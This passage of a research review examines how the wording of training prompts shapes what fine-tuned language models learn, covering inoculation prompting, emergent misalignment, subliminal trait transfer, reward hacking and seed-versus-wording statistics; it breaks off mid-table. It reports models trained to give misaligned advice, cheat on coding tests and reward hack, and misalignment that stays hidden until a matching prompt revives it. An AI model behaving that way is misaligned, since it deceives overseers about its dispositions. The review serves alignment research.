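The topic of a question can have the same effect. In another experiment, GPT-4o was trained on recipes, 20% of which were for fish and contained poison. The model gave no misaligned answers to "How do I make a quick buck?", but 4.3% of its answers were misaligned when the question added "in the maritime industry". Rewording a system prompt wouldn't remove the cue in these experiments, because the cue is part of the task itself.

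The effect also depends on which model wrote the training answers. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, using a prompt that asked for them. When Qwen3-32B had written the answers, using the same prompt at test time produced misaligned replies to unrelated questions 21.6% of the time. When GPT-4.1 had written them itself, the rate was 11.6%, and prompts with a similar form but a harmless or opposite meaning had no effect.

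DeepSeek-V3.1 also gave fewer misaligned replies when its training data included the reasoning behind each answer (3.1%, compared with 6.3% after training on final answers alone). Dubiński and colleagues suggest that the reasoning supplies an innocent explanation for each wrong answer, much as an inoculation prompt does. This might help explain why inoculation has worked well in reinforcement learning, where models often learn from their own reasoning. But they used only supervised fine-tuning, and training Qwen3-32B on its own answers didn't help in the same way.

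### Matching prompts in subliminal learning

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) give an unusually clear example of a context mismatch in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They repeated the number-list experiment on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with several animals, and varied the system prompt in both training and testing. The table shows how often the model, fine-tuned with rank-32 LoRA, mentioned wolves when asked for its favourite animal.

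| Trained under | Tested under Qwen prompt | Tested under empty prompt | Tested under ChatGPT prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud. You are a helpful assistant." | 50.4% | 12.9% | 19.9% |
| Empty system prompt | 2.3% | 16.0% | 18.8% |
| "You are ChatGPT, created by OpenAI. You are a helpful assistant." | 0.7% | 13.0% | 95.7% |

In each column, the model whose training prompt matches the test prompt has the highest rate. The other two have similar rates, probably because both rates are close to how often the original model mentions wolves under that prompt. A researcher who trained under the Qwen prompt and tested under the ChatGPT prompt could easily conclude that the preference hadn't transferred.

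Nief and colleagues traced the effect to particular words. They switched the LoRA adapter on only while the model processed the word "Qwen" in its system prompt, and this recovered most of the effect for cats and eagles. When they switched the adapter on everywhere except that word, little of the effect remained.

Matching the training and test prompts wasn't sufficient, though. The rate was 74.4% when both used the name "Claude", but 10.8% when both used the same nonsense text and 13.2% when both used "You are helpful." These prompts differ in more than wording, but the results show that a prompt's content can matter even when it is the same in training and testing.

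The effect also depends on how the model is trained. It was weak when the LoRA rank was very low or very high, and it disappeared when Nief and colleagues trained all the model's weights. GPT-4.1 also seems to behave differently. In the owl experiment by Tan and colleagues, a training prompt about loving birds didn't stop the preference from spreading, even though the prompt was absent at test time.

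Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, studied a similar transfer from a Qwen3 model to Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They trained on ordinary chat answers and solutions to maths problems, with all mentions of the animal removed. They tried six system prompts during training, from meaningless "Lorem ipsum" text to a direct statement of love for the animal. The more specifically the prompt named the preference, the less of it transferred, and prompts that were too vague failed to suppress it. Since every prompt except the baseline was absent at test time, this is further evidence that the prompt's content matters.

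They also paraphrased the training questions while leaving the answers unchanged. This cut the preference for the animal from 34% to 22%, averaged over three animals, while maths accuracy stayed about the same (77% before and 78% after).

This result doesn't fit the mismatch explanation very well. The questions were already all different, so paraphrasing them didn't remove a fixed cue sentence. It may instead have weakened a subtle connection between each answer and the exact question the teacher model had seen. Paraphrasing the answers reduced the preference further, to 11% or 5% depending on the method, but lowered maths accuracy to 73% or 53%.

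### A skill that left its template behind

Models don't always tie what they learn to a fixed prompt. In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, models that learned to generate random numbers from a single prompt template kept the skill when the prompt was reworded at test time. The skill also carried over to very different requests, such as naming a random city. The fine-tuned models spread their probability over 10 to 100 times as many first tokens as before.

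The training prompts in this experiment covered nearly 2,000 combinations of distributions and parameters, and the model had to read them to know what to do. A fixed persona or a fact about Venus, by contrast, gives no information about the individual answer. That might make it more likely to become a simple on-off cue, although the experiment didn't test this. All the tests also asked for something random, so they shared a cue with the training data even when the wording changed.

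### How far each explanation reaches

A mismatch between training and test prompts can explain why a fixed prompt sometimes weakens wanted traits along with unwanted ones, why irrelevant sentences sometimes suppress misalignment, and why suppressed traits return under particular prompts. An experiment that compares a model trained under a special prompt with one trained under the test prompt therefore can't show that the special prompt's content was responsible unless it also includes a control trained under an irrelevant prompt.

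The mismatch is a much weaker explanation for a difference between two paraphrases. Wichers and colleagues tested both their "behave" and "respond" models without the added sentence, so the mismatch was practically the same, yet one prompt worked much better. The same is true of "malicious" and "evil". If these differences are real, the wording itself must have contributed.

The answer is less clear for ordinary task training. Shi and colleagues tested forgetting of an earlier task with one fixed instruction, and some of their 21 training instructions may have resembled it more than others. The differences they attribute to wording might therefore partly reflect similarity to the test prompt. They could check this by testing every model with several versions of the earlier task's instruction.

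Both explanations can also be true of the same result. Two paraphrases might teach the same trait, but one might tie it more closely to the training prompt. The models would then behave alike under their own training prompts and differently without them. Testing the "behave" and "respond" models only under a neutral prompt can't distinguish this from a difference in how much of the trait they learned. That would require at least testing both models under the neutral prompt and both training prompts, with several seeds for each.

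## Why would near-synonyms teach different things?

Researchers have proposed three explanations. A prompt that already produces a trait may leave less for training to teach. Two prompts that look alike may put the model in different internal states, so that training changes different parts of its behaviour. And under some wordings, the updates for a new task may interfere less with the model's existing abilities. The first explanation accounts for more of the inoculation results than the other two. But most of the supporting experiments compare prompts that differ in meaning, so they are better evidence about context in general than about wording.

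### Less surprise, less learning

Tan and colleagues suggest that an inoculation prompt works by making the training answers less surprising to the model. The loss formula shows why this could matter. Let p be the probability that the model's answer shows the trait, and let z be the log-odds of the trait, log(p/(1 − p)). Then

d(−log p)/dz = −(1 − p).

The push on the log-odds is therefore 0.9 when the trait has a probability of 10%, 0.1 at 90% and 0.01 at 99%. The gradient for every weight contains this factor, so if the prompt already produces the trait nearly every time, training on the trait hardly changes the weights.

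A toy model shows what this could do to behaviour under other prompts. Its numbers are an illustration and don't come from an experiment. Suppose that the log-odds under a training prompt *t* are

z_t = a + b_t,

where a is shared by all prompts and b_t belongs to this prompt alone. Under the default prompt only a counts, and the trait starts there at 10%. Both parts contribute equally to z_t, so gradient descent raises them at the same rate. Training stops when the trait reaches 99% under the training prompt. Each part has then supplied half of the rise:

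final a = initial a + ½(log 99 − initial z_t).

| Trait under the training prompt, before training | Rise in log-odds during training | Trait under the default prompt, after training |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.8 | 76.8% |
| 50% | 4.6 | 52.5% |
| 90% | 2.4 | 26.9% |

All three models behave identically under their own training prompts, so testing them with those prompts would show no effect of wording. Under the default prompt, they differ by up to 50 points.

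The toy model also reproduces the effect of an irrelevant sentence. When the training prompt leaves the trait at 10%, it does not elicit the trait, yet the default rate after training is 77%, compared with 99% after training under the default prompt. The rate is 22 points lower because of conditionalization, meaning that part of the learning went into b_t.

Two near-synonyms could differ in how strongly they elicit the trait or in how much of the learning becomes tied to them. Even a small difference in elicitation can matter. A prompt that elicits the trait 99% of the time at the start of training leaves the default rate at 10%, compared with 27% for a prompt that starts at 90%. A developer who sampled a few answers under each would probably say that both prompts "work".

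### The same idea as an equation

Wichers and colleagues give a more general version. They write T for the strength of a trait and assume that training always brings the trait to the level T* in the training answers, as long as the training prompt is present. The change under the neutral prompt is then

T(after, neutral) − T(before, neutral) = k [T* − T(before, inoculation prompt)].

The factor k is the share of the training effect that carries over to the neutral prompt. The toy model is the special case k = ½, with the effect measured in log-odds. If k were 1, all the learning would go into the shared part, and the three default rates in the table would be 99%, 92% and 55%. Eliciting the trait beforehand would still help, but an irrelevant prompt would have no effect.

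To test the equation, Wichers and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini, a smaller OpenAI model, write answers that were both playful and brief, then fine-tuned the same model on them. They used 3,372 instructions, half for training and half for testing. Each instruction ended by asking for a response in ordinary training and for a *brief* response in inoculated training. The inoculated model learned almost all of the playfulness but almost none of the brevity.

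They then tried the same thing with answers that were empathetic and playful, and asked for a playful response during training. This worked badly, because the model failed to learn empathy as well. Playful answers tend to be warm, so the word "playful" had already produced some of the empathy that training was supposed to teach.

This second result suggests how near-synonyms could teach different things. Two words may elicit the unwanted trait equally well but differ in which other traits they elicit, and training no longer needs to teach those traits either. "Malicious" and "evil" could differ in this way, although the experiments with GPT-4.1 didn't measure such side effects.

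Across eight traits and four combinations of data and prompt, Wichers and colleagues found that k was close to 1, and slightly lower for large effects. That doesn't fit the experiments in which an irrelevant sentence suppressed a trait, since those imply a k well below 1. One possible reason is that the training and test prompts here differed by a single adjective, which gave the model little to associate with what it learned, whereas a long persona description in the system prompt gives it much more. If so, k depends on the wording, and the equation can't predict a prompt's effect until somebody has measured k for that prompt.

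The equation includes only the effect on the answers. *Shifting the Gradient* (2026), a study of defensive training methods, also computes the loss on the system and user messages, and it gives each example one of three inoculation prompts at random. The model therefore trains on the words of the prompt too, so rewording the prompt changes the target text as well as the context. The extra effect is probably small, because a model soon learns to predict three repeated sentences.

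### Alice, Bob and the capital letters

If surprise is what matters, a prompt's effect should depend on what the model predicts will follow it, regardless of what its words mean to a human reader. Tan and colleagues tested this with names, in a two-trait version of the experiment in which Alice spoke German. They first trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to write in capitals under "You are Alice.", in Spanish under "You are Bob." and in ordinary English under "You are a helpful assistant." Then they trained it on answers in capitalized Spanish, under either the Alice or the Bob prompt.

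"You are Bob." worked about as well as an explicit statement that the model speaks Spanish. In both cases, the model learned to write in capitals but mostly did not learn to write in Spanish. "You are Bob." has no ordinary connection to Spanish, but it became an inoculation prompt because the model had learned to expect Spanish after it. This is the best evidence for the surprise account, since the experimenters created the expectation themselves.

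Alice's name worked less well. Training under it should have kept the model from learning to capitalize while still letting it learn Spanish. Tan and colleagues asked ten questions with one-word answers, such as the common word for H2O, and tracked the probability of "Agua" against "WATER". After training under Alice's name, the average log-probability of the uncapitalized Spanish answers levelled off at about −5, or a probability of about 0.7%. The name shifted learning in the expected direction, but much less than an explicit request for capitals did. Tan and colleagues don't explain the difference. Perhaps the first stage taught the link between Alice and capitals less firmly, which one could check by measuring how surprising the second-stage answers were under each name.

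On the same ten questions, with an explicit Spanish prompt in training, the probability of the capitalized English answers soon rose to nearly 100%, while the probability of the uncapitalized Spanish answers levelled off early. We would expect this plateau if the pressure to learn Spanish had run out. But a weaker version of the account would also predict it, since any prompt that blocks Spanish, for whatever reason, should produce a flat curve.

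### Where surprise has trouble

On a simple reading of the surprise account, inoculation shouldn't have worked in the coding experiment by Wichers and colleagues, because the base model never cheated when asked to, before it was trained.

The account could still be right for either of two reasons. First, a prompt could raise the probability of a cheating answer from one in a million to one in a thousand without producing a single cheat in a few hundred samples. That is a rise of about 7 in log-odds, more than the rise from 10% to 90%, and it would show up in the loss on the training answers. Second, the base model may have learned to follow instructions in the first few dozen training steps, after which the request to cheat did make the cheats predictable. Measuring the loss under each prompt, before training and at intervals during it, would test both ideas.

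Another difficult case involves harmless answers. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. This caused some emergent misalignment, but training with the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant." greatly reduced it. It isn't obvious that an evil assistant would be more likely to enjoy bad recorder playing. They suggest that the model infers ill intent from the data and that the prompt accounts for it. That may be right, but it stretches the meaning of surprise, because the prompt would have to account for a motive the model has inferred. It's also hard to predict which motives a model will infer.

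The owl result is odd in a different way, because "You hate owls" prevented a preference *for* owls from spreading. Tan and colleagues point to work by Amir Zur and colleagues, who found that telling a model to love owls makes certain unrelated tokens more likely, including some of the numbers in its lists. If merely mentioning owls has the same effect, a prompt about hating owls would make the number lists less surprising, just as a prompt about loving them does. "You love birds" might not. The surprise account could then still be right, but how much a prompt reduces surprise would have little to do with its meaning. Someone could settle this without any training by computing the loss on the number lists under each of the four prompts.

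### Similar text, different internal states

The surprise explanation is about how much a model learns from an example. It explains less well which prompts bring a suppressed trait back, and why "You write secure code." is one of them.

In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Rose Nayoung Kwon, Samy Mammeri and colleagues looked for an answer in the model's hidden states. A hidden state is the long list of numbers that a layer of a language model uses to represent the text processed so far. The number of words two prompts share doesn't determine how similar their hidden states are.

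They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters on five kinds of bad advice: medical, financial, legal, security and extreme sports. Every training example included the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant." When tested, the 7-billion-parameter models gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time with no system prompt and 48.1% of the time with the malicious prompt. They tested 18 system prompts in all, including "You give risky advice.", "You write secure code." and "Answer as yourself."

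For each prompt, they recorded the hidden state just before the model began its answer, using different questions from those in the misalignment test. They compared its direction with that of the average hidden state over the training examples. They also compared the prompts' texts, using a model that scores similarity of meaning. A second experiment used foreign-language answers in capitals, with "You always capitalize your responses." as the inoculation prompt. The table shows the rank correlation between each kind of similarity and how often the trait came back. A value of 1 means the two orderings agree perfectly.

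| Trait and model | Hidden-state similarity | Text similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment, 7B | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Misalignment, 14B | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Capital letters, 7B | 0.90 | −0.24 |
| Capital letters, 14B | 0.92 | −0.19 |

The capital-letters case is the clearest example of why a prompt's wording can mislead. The test prompts included "Write like a royal herald." and "Respond as a town crier calling news through the streets." Neither mentions capitals, but proclamations often have them. "Do not write in uppercase." is much closer in subject to the inoculation prompt, but it is the opposite instruction.

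The comparison may slightly favour hidden states, because Kwon and colleagues used the layer with the highest correlation, while the text measure had no such setting to tune. They do describe the search for that layer as using a held-out set of prompts. Some of the prompts also explicitly ask for bad behaviour, so part of the correlation could come from the model simply following instructions. The result is also only correlational, since they didn't alter the hidden state to see whether the trait would change too.

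The experiment also didn't test the effect of wording in training, because it varied the test prompt and kept one training prompt for each trait. It shows that a trait returns when the test prompt puts the model in a state like the one it trained in. Two paraphrases would therefore teach different things if they put the model in different states during training, because the trait would then return under different test prompts. This is plausible, but showing it would require training models under both paraphrases.

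### How far a prompt is from the default persona

Zhao and colleagues varied the training prompt. In their Persona Hierarchy Model, they propose that a chat model has a default persona, which it shows when no system prompt gives it another, and that this persona influences its behaviour under all other prompts. In their account, training under a prompt close to the default changes the default persona, so the behaviour spreads to other prompts, while training under a distant prompt mainly changes a local persona and the behaviour stays there.

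In an early example of this, they trained Qwen3-4B, without a system prompt, to accept harmful requests. The behavior partly carried over when they added a prompt instructing the model to refuse such requests. It still accepted 26% of them, while the original model accepted none.

Zhao and colleagues ran their main test on their 120 models, which were trained on mentions of goblins, short reasoning, sycophancy or reward hacking. Before any training, they ran 10,000 passages of web text through each model under each prompt and averaged the hidden states. They measured how far a prompt is from the default persona by the distance between its average and the default prompt's. Greater distance went with greater narrowness, meaning that the trait stayed more confined to its training prompt. The average correlation was 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so distance accounts for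 roughly half of the variation in narrowness in Qwen and a third in Llama. The correlation varied between traits, and they recommend using distance only to rank prompts.

How well a prompt contains a trait seems to depend on more than whether the prompt elicits it. In one experiment, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained on risky financial advice under four system prompts, none of which asked for bad advice. When the prompt was a random code string, misalignment was 11 points more common with the prompt than without it. When the prompt told the model it was a homunculus, an artificial being made by alchemy, the gap was 39 points. Neither prompt elicits the trait, so if elicitation were all that mattered, both gaps should be similarly small.

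A prompt's distance from the model's default persona might also explain the odd result with honesty prompts, where asking for an honest character made honesty spread in some tasks and asking for honest behaviour had the opposite effect. A chat model's default persona is already close to an assistant that values honesty, so training under that description might change the shared persona. Nobody has measured how far either prompt is from the default.

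### Moving a prompt closer

A correlation across 15 prompts could have many causes, so Zhao and colleagues also intervened on the models. In one set of experiments, they ran a trained model and replaced some of its hidden states at one layer with those of the untrained model. If the trait then faded, the replaced states had been supporting it. The states at the system prompt mattered more in models whose trait stayed close to the training prompt, while the states at the tokens that open the assistant's turn mattered more in models whose trait spread to other prompts. Those opening tokens are the same under every prompt. In one model that reward hacked broadly, replacing the states at these tokens at a single middle layer cut reward hacking from 72% to 46%.

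This roughly locates the shared and local parts of the toy model in the network. It is weaker evidence for personas specifically, because a behaviour that appears only with a certain prompt has to depend on that prompt's tokens, whether or not they describe a character.

They also trained models in two stages, first under the default prompt and then under another. For goblins, the second stage alone taught a habit that appeared in 64% of answers under its own prompt and 0.4% under others. After the first stage, the rate under other prompts was already 46%, and adding the second stage raised it by 22 points to 68%. Under the surprise account, the second stage should have spread the habit less in this case, because the goblins were no longer surprising. The reward hacking result is less convincing because most of the spread came directly from the first stage, and the second raised the rate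 under other prompts by only 6.5 points, from 64.5% to 71%.

The closest thing to a controlled test used web text with no goblins or hacking in it. Zhao and colleagues trained the model to respond under a playful-mentor prompt as it would by default. They then taught it the three traits under that prompt as usual. As controls, they matched the mentor to a different persona, or matched two unrelated personas to each other.

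| Preparation | Distance from default | Narrowness: goblins | Narrowness: sycophancy | Narrowness: reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0221 | 61.9 | 26.0 | 18.5 |
| Mentor matched to default | 0.0014 | 51.3 | 5.6 | −0.1 |
| Mentor matched to an angel | 0.0106 | 60.4 | 11.3 | 7.4 |
| An echo matched to an amnesiac | 0.0211 | 62.4 | 16.9 | 26.0 |

Matching the mentor to the default persona made all three traits spread more, as predicted. But in the bottom row, the narrowness of sycophancy fell by 9 points while the distance hardly moved, so some of the change in sycophancy came from the extra training itself. The goblin trait also stayed mostly confined to the mentor even after the distance fell by 94%. Distance, or something closely tied to it, has a causal role here but leaves a lot unexplained.

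Hardly any of these prompts are paraphrases of each other, which is the larger problem for the present question. The distance between "You are malicious." and "You are evil." may be tiny compared with the distances in this experiment, and then the persona account would predict almost no difference in what they teach. Or "malicious" may be surprisingly far from the default, which would help explain why misalignment learned under it stays hidden. Measuring these distances would be an easy place to start, since it takes only a set of texts and an open model.

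### Updates that clash

Shi and colleagues offer the only explanation with evidence from paraphrases of ordinary instructions. They start from the fact that one update serves one task and affects them all. Suppose a small training step on the current task has gradient g₂, and an earlier task has gradient g₁. With a step size η, the earlier task's loss changes by about

−η g₁ · g₂ = −η |g₁| |g₂| cos θ,

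where θ is the angle between the two gradients. If they point in similar directions, practising the new task also helps the old one. If they point in opposite directions, it causes forgetting.

Researchers took a Llama-2-7b-chat model that had already learned one task and computed its gradients for a second task under four paraphrases, chosen to span the range of pre-update loss. This loss is the model's average prediction error on the target answers before training on them. Paraphrases with lower loss produced gradients that aligned more closely with those for the earlier task and for an unseen task.

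They think a high-loss prompt leaves out information the model needs, so fine-tuning must store a lot of task-specific detail in the weights. A low-loss prompt lets the model use abilities it already has, and the remaining updates are more useful on other tasks.

The measurements fit this, but they cover only four prompts on each of two task sequences. They are also limited to the first step of training and the top 8 of the model's 32 layers, whereas Zhao and colleagues found that trained behaviours depended most on the middle layers of their models. The angle also doesn't reflect the size of the update. A low-loss prompt may cause less forgetting simply because |g₂| is smaller, in which case the explanation would again be surprise.

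The alignment could also come from a shared style of instruction. Shi and colleagues computed the gradients for the other tasks under their original instructions, which all come from the same collection. A paraphrase that resembles those instructions in style might have both a lower loss and more similar gradients without providing any more information about the task. Repeating the measurement with reworded instructions for the other tasks would help to rule this out.

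### Does low loss spread learning or contain it?

The accounts seem to disagree about the effect of a low-loss prompt, one that makes the answers predictable. In inoculation, the trait doesn't spread when the model is trained with such a prompt, whereas Shi and colleagues find that the model does better on other tasks, which they attribute to learning that generalizes.

Part of the conflict is only apparent, because forgetting an old task and misbehaving under a neutral prompt are both side effects of training. If a low-loss prompt means a smaller change to the shared part of the model, it should reduce both.

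Better performance on unseen tasks is harder to explain this way. A smaller change should reduce any damage that training on one task does to unseen tasks, but it should also reduce any benefit. The main results of Shi and colleagues allow a rough check. They trained four models on sequences of tasks, using either the original instructions or the lowest-loss paraphrases, and recorded how each step changed performance on tasks still to come. In 35 of the 48 comparisons, training with the original instructions helped later tasks on average. The low-loss paraphrases increased that help in 32 of the 35.

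So doing less damage probably isn't the full explanation. The check is far from decisive, because many of the comparisons share tasks and instructions. Each figure is also an average over several steps, so if training helped some later tasks a lot and harmed others a little, reducing only the harm would still raise the average.

A better reconciliation may be that the two lines of research measure different things. Inoculation researchers test whether the trained behaviour appears under another prompt. Shi and colleagues test whether *other* abilities survive or improve, and they test the trained task only under its own training prompt. Both findings could be true. After low-loss training, the model might summarise reviews less well when the instruction changes, while remaining better at judging sentiment. On this view, fine-tuning doesn't have to store in the weights what the prompt already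 supplies. That is welcome when the prompt supplies a bad habit and harmless when it supplies something the model could already do, but it would be a problem if the prompt supplied the skill the developer wanted to teach.

An experiment could separate these possibilities by splitting the loss into two parts. Each question would have two French answers, one playful and one plain. For each candidate paraphrase, the loss on the plain answers shows how well the wording prepares the model for the task, and the difference in loss between the plain and playful answers shows how strongly the wording elicits playfulness. The experimenter would choose paraphrases across which these two quantities vary independently, record each paraphrase's distance from the default persona, and train on only the playful answers, with several seeds per paraphrase.

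The experimenter would then use the same neutral prompts to test each model on playfulness, French, an earlier task and an unseen task. They should compare the models after equal numbers of steps and also at equal final loss, since a model that has simply learned less would otherwise look well protected.

If surprise about the trait is the cause, wordings that elicit it more strongly should lead to less playfulness under neutral prompts, even when their loss on the plain answers is the same. If the persona account is right, wordings with equal losses should still differ according to their distance from the default, and French and playfulness should become narrower together. If gradient conflict is the main cause, the loss on the plain answers should predict scores on the earlier and unseen tasks, regardless of how playfulness changes. If French also weakens under neutral prompts as that loss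 falls, the low-loss wordings that protect old skills do so partly by keeping the new skill tied to its prompt.

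## How can the effect of wording be told apart from chance, and how should it be reported?

When two fine-tuned models behave differently, the cause could be the wording of their training prompts, their seeds, or the limited number of answers in the test. Separating these causes takes several wordings and several seeds per wording. Many studies repeat only the seed, so their error bars are too narrow for a general claim about a technique.

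### The parts of a single result

Suppose a researcher fine-tunes a model and measures how often it shows a trait. The result Y of one training run is

Y = μ + W + S + I + E,

where

- μ is the overall mean, across all wordings and seeds;
- W is the effect of this wording;
- S is the effect of this seed;
- I is their interaction, meaning anything this seed does only in combination with this wording;
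- E is evaluation noise, which arises because the model gives a limited number of answers.

If the last four parts vary independently around zero, their variances add up to the variance of Y. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) makes similar assumptions in a model of errors in text labelling and benchmark scores. Rewording a test prompt takes little compute, but here each new combination of wording and seed requires another training run.

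Evaluation noise is the easiest part to calculate. A rate p from n independent answers has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). For a rate near 40%, that is 1.7 percentage points with 800 answers and 3.5 points with 200. Collecting more answers reduces this noise but not the variation between training runs.

### Crossing wordings with seeds

In a crossed design, the researcher trains a model for every combination of wording and seed. The grid below shows invented trait rates, in per cent, for nine models tested with the same evaluation prompt.

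| Training prompt | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording A | 57 | 51 | 48 | 52 |
| Wording B | 42 | 42 | 36 | 40 |
| Wording C | 30 | 27 | 27 | 28 |
| Average | 43 | 40 | 37 | 40 |

The researcher can estimate each part as follows:

1. Predict each cell from its row and column averages. For wording A and seed 1, the prediction is 52 + 43 − 40 = 55, so 2 points are left over. The squares of all nine leftovers add up to 18. Dividing by (3 − 1) × (3 − 1) = 4 gives a variance of 4.5 for interaction and evaluation noise together.
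2. Take the variance of the three wording averages, which is 144. A third of the leftover variance is still in each average, so subtract 1.5. The wording variance is 142.5, a standard deviation of 11.9 points.
3. Do the same with the seed averages. Their variance is 9, which leaves 7.5 after the subtraction, or a standard deviation of 2.7 points.
4. Calculate the evaluation noise. With 800 answers per model, its variance is about 3, so about 1.5 of the leftover 4.5 comes from the interaction.

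Without the subtraction in the second step, some of the noise would count as an effect of wording. *Brittlebench* (2026) divides variation in test scores in a similar way and treats its prompt component as an upper bound.

Using the same seeds for every wording also makes comparisons more precise. Seed by seed, wording A beats wording B by 15, 9 and 12 points, so the average difference of 12 has a standard error of 1.7, compared with 3.3 if the pairing is ignored. Pairing helps only if seeds that score high under one wording tend to score high under another, which the researcher can check in the grid.

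Three wordings are too few to give a good estimate of how much results vary between wordings. The same is true of seeds. In a fine-tuning experiment in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), three runs of one recipe had a standard deviation of 4.4 points, with a 95% interval of 2.3 to 27.7 for the true value. By the same calculation, if three wordings had a standard deviation of 12 points, the interval would be 6 to 75. With ten wordings, it would be 8 to 22.

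Evaluation prompts add a third dimension to the grid and take little extra compute, because they require no further training. Five wordings and three seeds make 15 models, and testing each under eight prompts makes 120 tests. The interaction between training wording and evaluation prompt is especially important because it would show whether one wording ties a trait to its context more than another does. Averaging over the evaluation prompts could hide this interaction, just as it could hide the misalignment that Dubiński and colleagues found only under certain prompts, so a study should report the result for each prompt separately.

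### One prompt as a sample of many

It is risky to test one wording of an instruction and then make a claim about the instruction in general. The psychologist Herbert Clark described this problem in 1973 and called it the *language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) retells his example, which he took from an earlier paper by Edmund Coleman, and applies it to claims about what GPT-4 can do.

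In the example, an experimenter wants to show that some measurement is higher for nouns than for verbs. The experimenter picks some nouns and verbs at random, tests many people on them, and gets a statistically significant result. A second experimenter picks different words and gets a significant result in the opposite direction. The two results can't both be true of nouns and verbs in general, even though each can be correct for the words tested. Testing more people wouldn't resolve the conflict, because each experiment used too few words.

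In fine-tuning, seeds correspond to the people and wordings to the words. Running more seeds with "You are malicious." gives a better estimate of that sentence's effect, but very little information about the effects of other requests for malice.

The size of the problem depends on how much wordings vary. In this invented example, the standard deviation is 12 points between wordings and 4 points between seeds, and there is no other noise. A researcher trains five models under one wording, with a different seed for each. The standard error of their average is

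4/√5 = 1.8 points.

This is the right figure for a developer who will use exactly that prompt. For a claim about the instruction in general, the choice of wording adds its own error:

√(12² + 4²/5) = 12.1 points.

If the researcher had spread the same five runs over five randomly chosen wordings, the error would have been

√((12² + 4²)/5) = 5.7 points.

An interval of the first average plus or minus two of its standard errors would contain the true average across wordings only about 23% of the time.

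| Training runs | How the researcher uses them | Standard error for the instruction in general |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | One wording, five seeds | 12.1 |
| 5 | Five wordings, one seed each | 5.7 |
| 25 | Five wordings, five seeds each | 5.4 |
| 25 | 25 wordings, one seed each | 2.5 |

The table assumes a fresh seed for every run. Increasing the number of runs from five to 25 barely helps if the number of wordings stays at five. Spreading a fixed number of runs over more wordings never makes the estimate of the average worse, even when results vary more between seeds than between wordings.

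But a design with one run per wording can't show whether the differences come from the wordings or the seeds. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) points out that prompting studies with a single answer per prompt have the same problem, because an analysis that ignores one source of randomness attributes its variation to the other sources and overstates their effects. Training with one seed on each of many wordings can therefore make wording look too important, and training with five seeds on a single wording can make a technique look too reliable. A reasonable compromise would be to train once on each of ten wordings and repeat three or four of them with more seeds.

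Wording also affects comparisons between techniques. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using language models to rate language learners' responses, recommends a coefficient for studies that rank things:

variance of the real differences / (variance of the real differences + variance of the error).

A coefficient of 1 would mean a perfectly dependable ranking. Suppose a researcher compares several training techniques, each with its own prompt, and the techniques' real effects have a standard deviation of 10 points. With the figures from the invented example, testing each technique with one wording and five seeds would give a coefficient of 0.40, while testing it with five wordings and one seed for each wording would give 0.76.

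### Which wordings belong in the sample?

Nobody can list every possible wording, so researchers have to define the set they are sampling from. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* treats the choice of set as a question about the subject matter, which statistics can't answer. A paraphrase that adds a criterion counts as a different instrument and doesn't belong in the sample. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines* calls for variants that do not change the task, the inserted content, the answer format, the amount of reasoning or the scoring method.

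These rules would exclude some of the looser paraphrase pairs in the fine-tuning experiments, such as the long and short owl prompts. Keeping them would make the wording effect look larger than it is.

The source of the paraphrases also matters, because twenty rewordings by one language model only sample what that model tends to write, which may be narrower or stranger than what developers write. It would be better to combine paraphrases from several people and models, have readers who don't know the results remove any that change the request, and fix the list before training begins.

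To measure how much a result depends on the choice of one wording, a researcher has to train a separate model on each wording. Riché and Warncke instead mixed thousands of paraphrases into the training data of a single model, which shows what a model learns from varied wording.

### Reporting the best of several wordings

Researchers who try several wordings naturally want to present the one that worked best. This overstates the technique, for two reasons.

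One reason a wording can come out ahead is luck. Suppose ten wordings are equally good and each gets one run, with a standard deviation of 4 points between seeds. On average, the best of the ten will score about 6.2 points above their true mean. Training the winner again with new seeds would remove this advantage, because the new runs would not have been chosen for their high scores.

The other reason not to report only the best wording applies even when that wording really is better. If wordings differ with a standard deviation of 12 points, the best of ten wordings, each run once, will score about 19.5 points above the average. Only about 2 of those points are luck, and the other 17.5 are a real advantage that would appear again in new runs. But a developer who writes a single prompt for a new trait should expect the average result. The report therefore needs to give the average and the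 worst wording too, or present the search for a wording as part of the technique and include the training runs it requires.

If the researcher picks the winning wording and retests it with fresh seeds on the same questions, a wording that happens to suit those questions will keep its advantage. Testing the winning wording on questions that weren't used to choose it removes this bias.

In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) show how strong this kind of bias can be. They looked for measurements inside a network that predict how well it generalizes. For each measurement, they tried every layer and kept the highest correlation. The averages ranged from 0.35 to 0.56, but a random measurement also reached 0.4 when they picked its best layer.

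The same comparison works for prompts. A researcher who tries ten inoculation prompts could also try ten irrelevant ones and compare the best of each group. The baseline technique needs a similar search. Wichers and colleagues partly did this in their sycophancy experiment, where they showed the best of seven warnings for the baseline but tried 16 inoculation prompts. Their main charts for the coding and review experiments show both the best and the worst inoculation prompt, which gives readers a much better idea of the range.

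### What the studies did

Few fine-tuning studies compare many seeds, mainly because training is expensive. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), which used three seeds to study cognitive biases in language models, notes that researchers have hardly explored how training randomness affects such behaviour. The studies most relevant to wording differ a lot in what they repeated:

| Study | Training wordings | Training runs per condition |
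|---|---|---|
| Wichers and colleagues | 4 to 16 inoculation prompts per experiment | At least five in most experiments, at least ten for the reviews |
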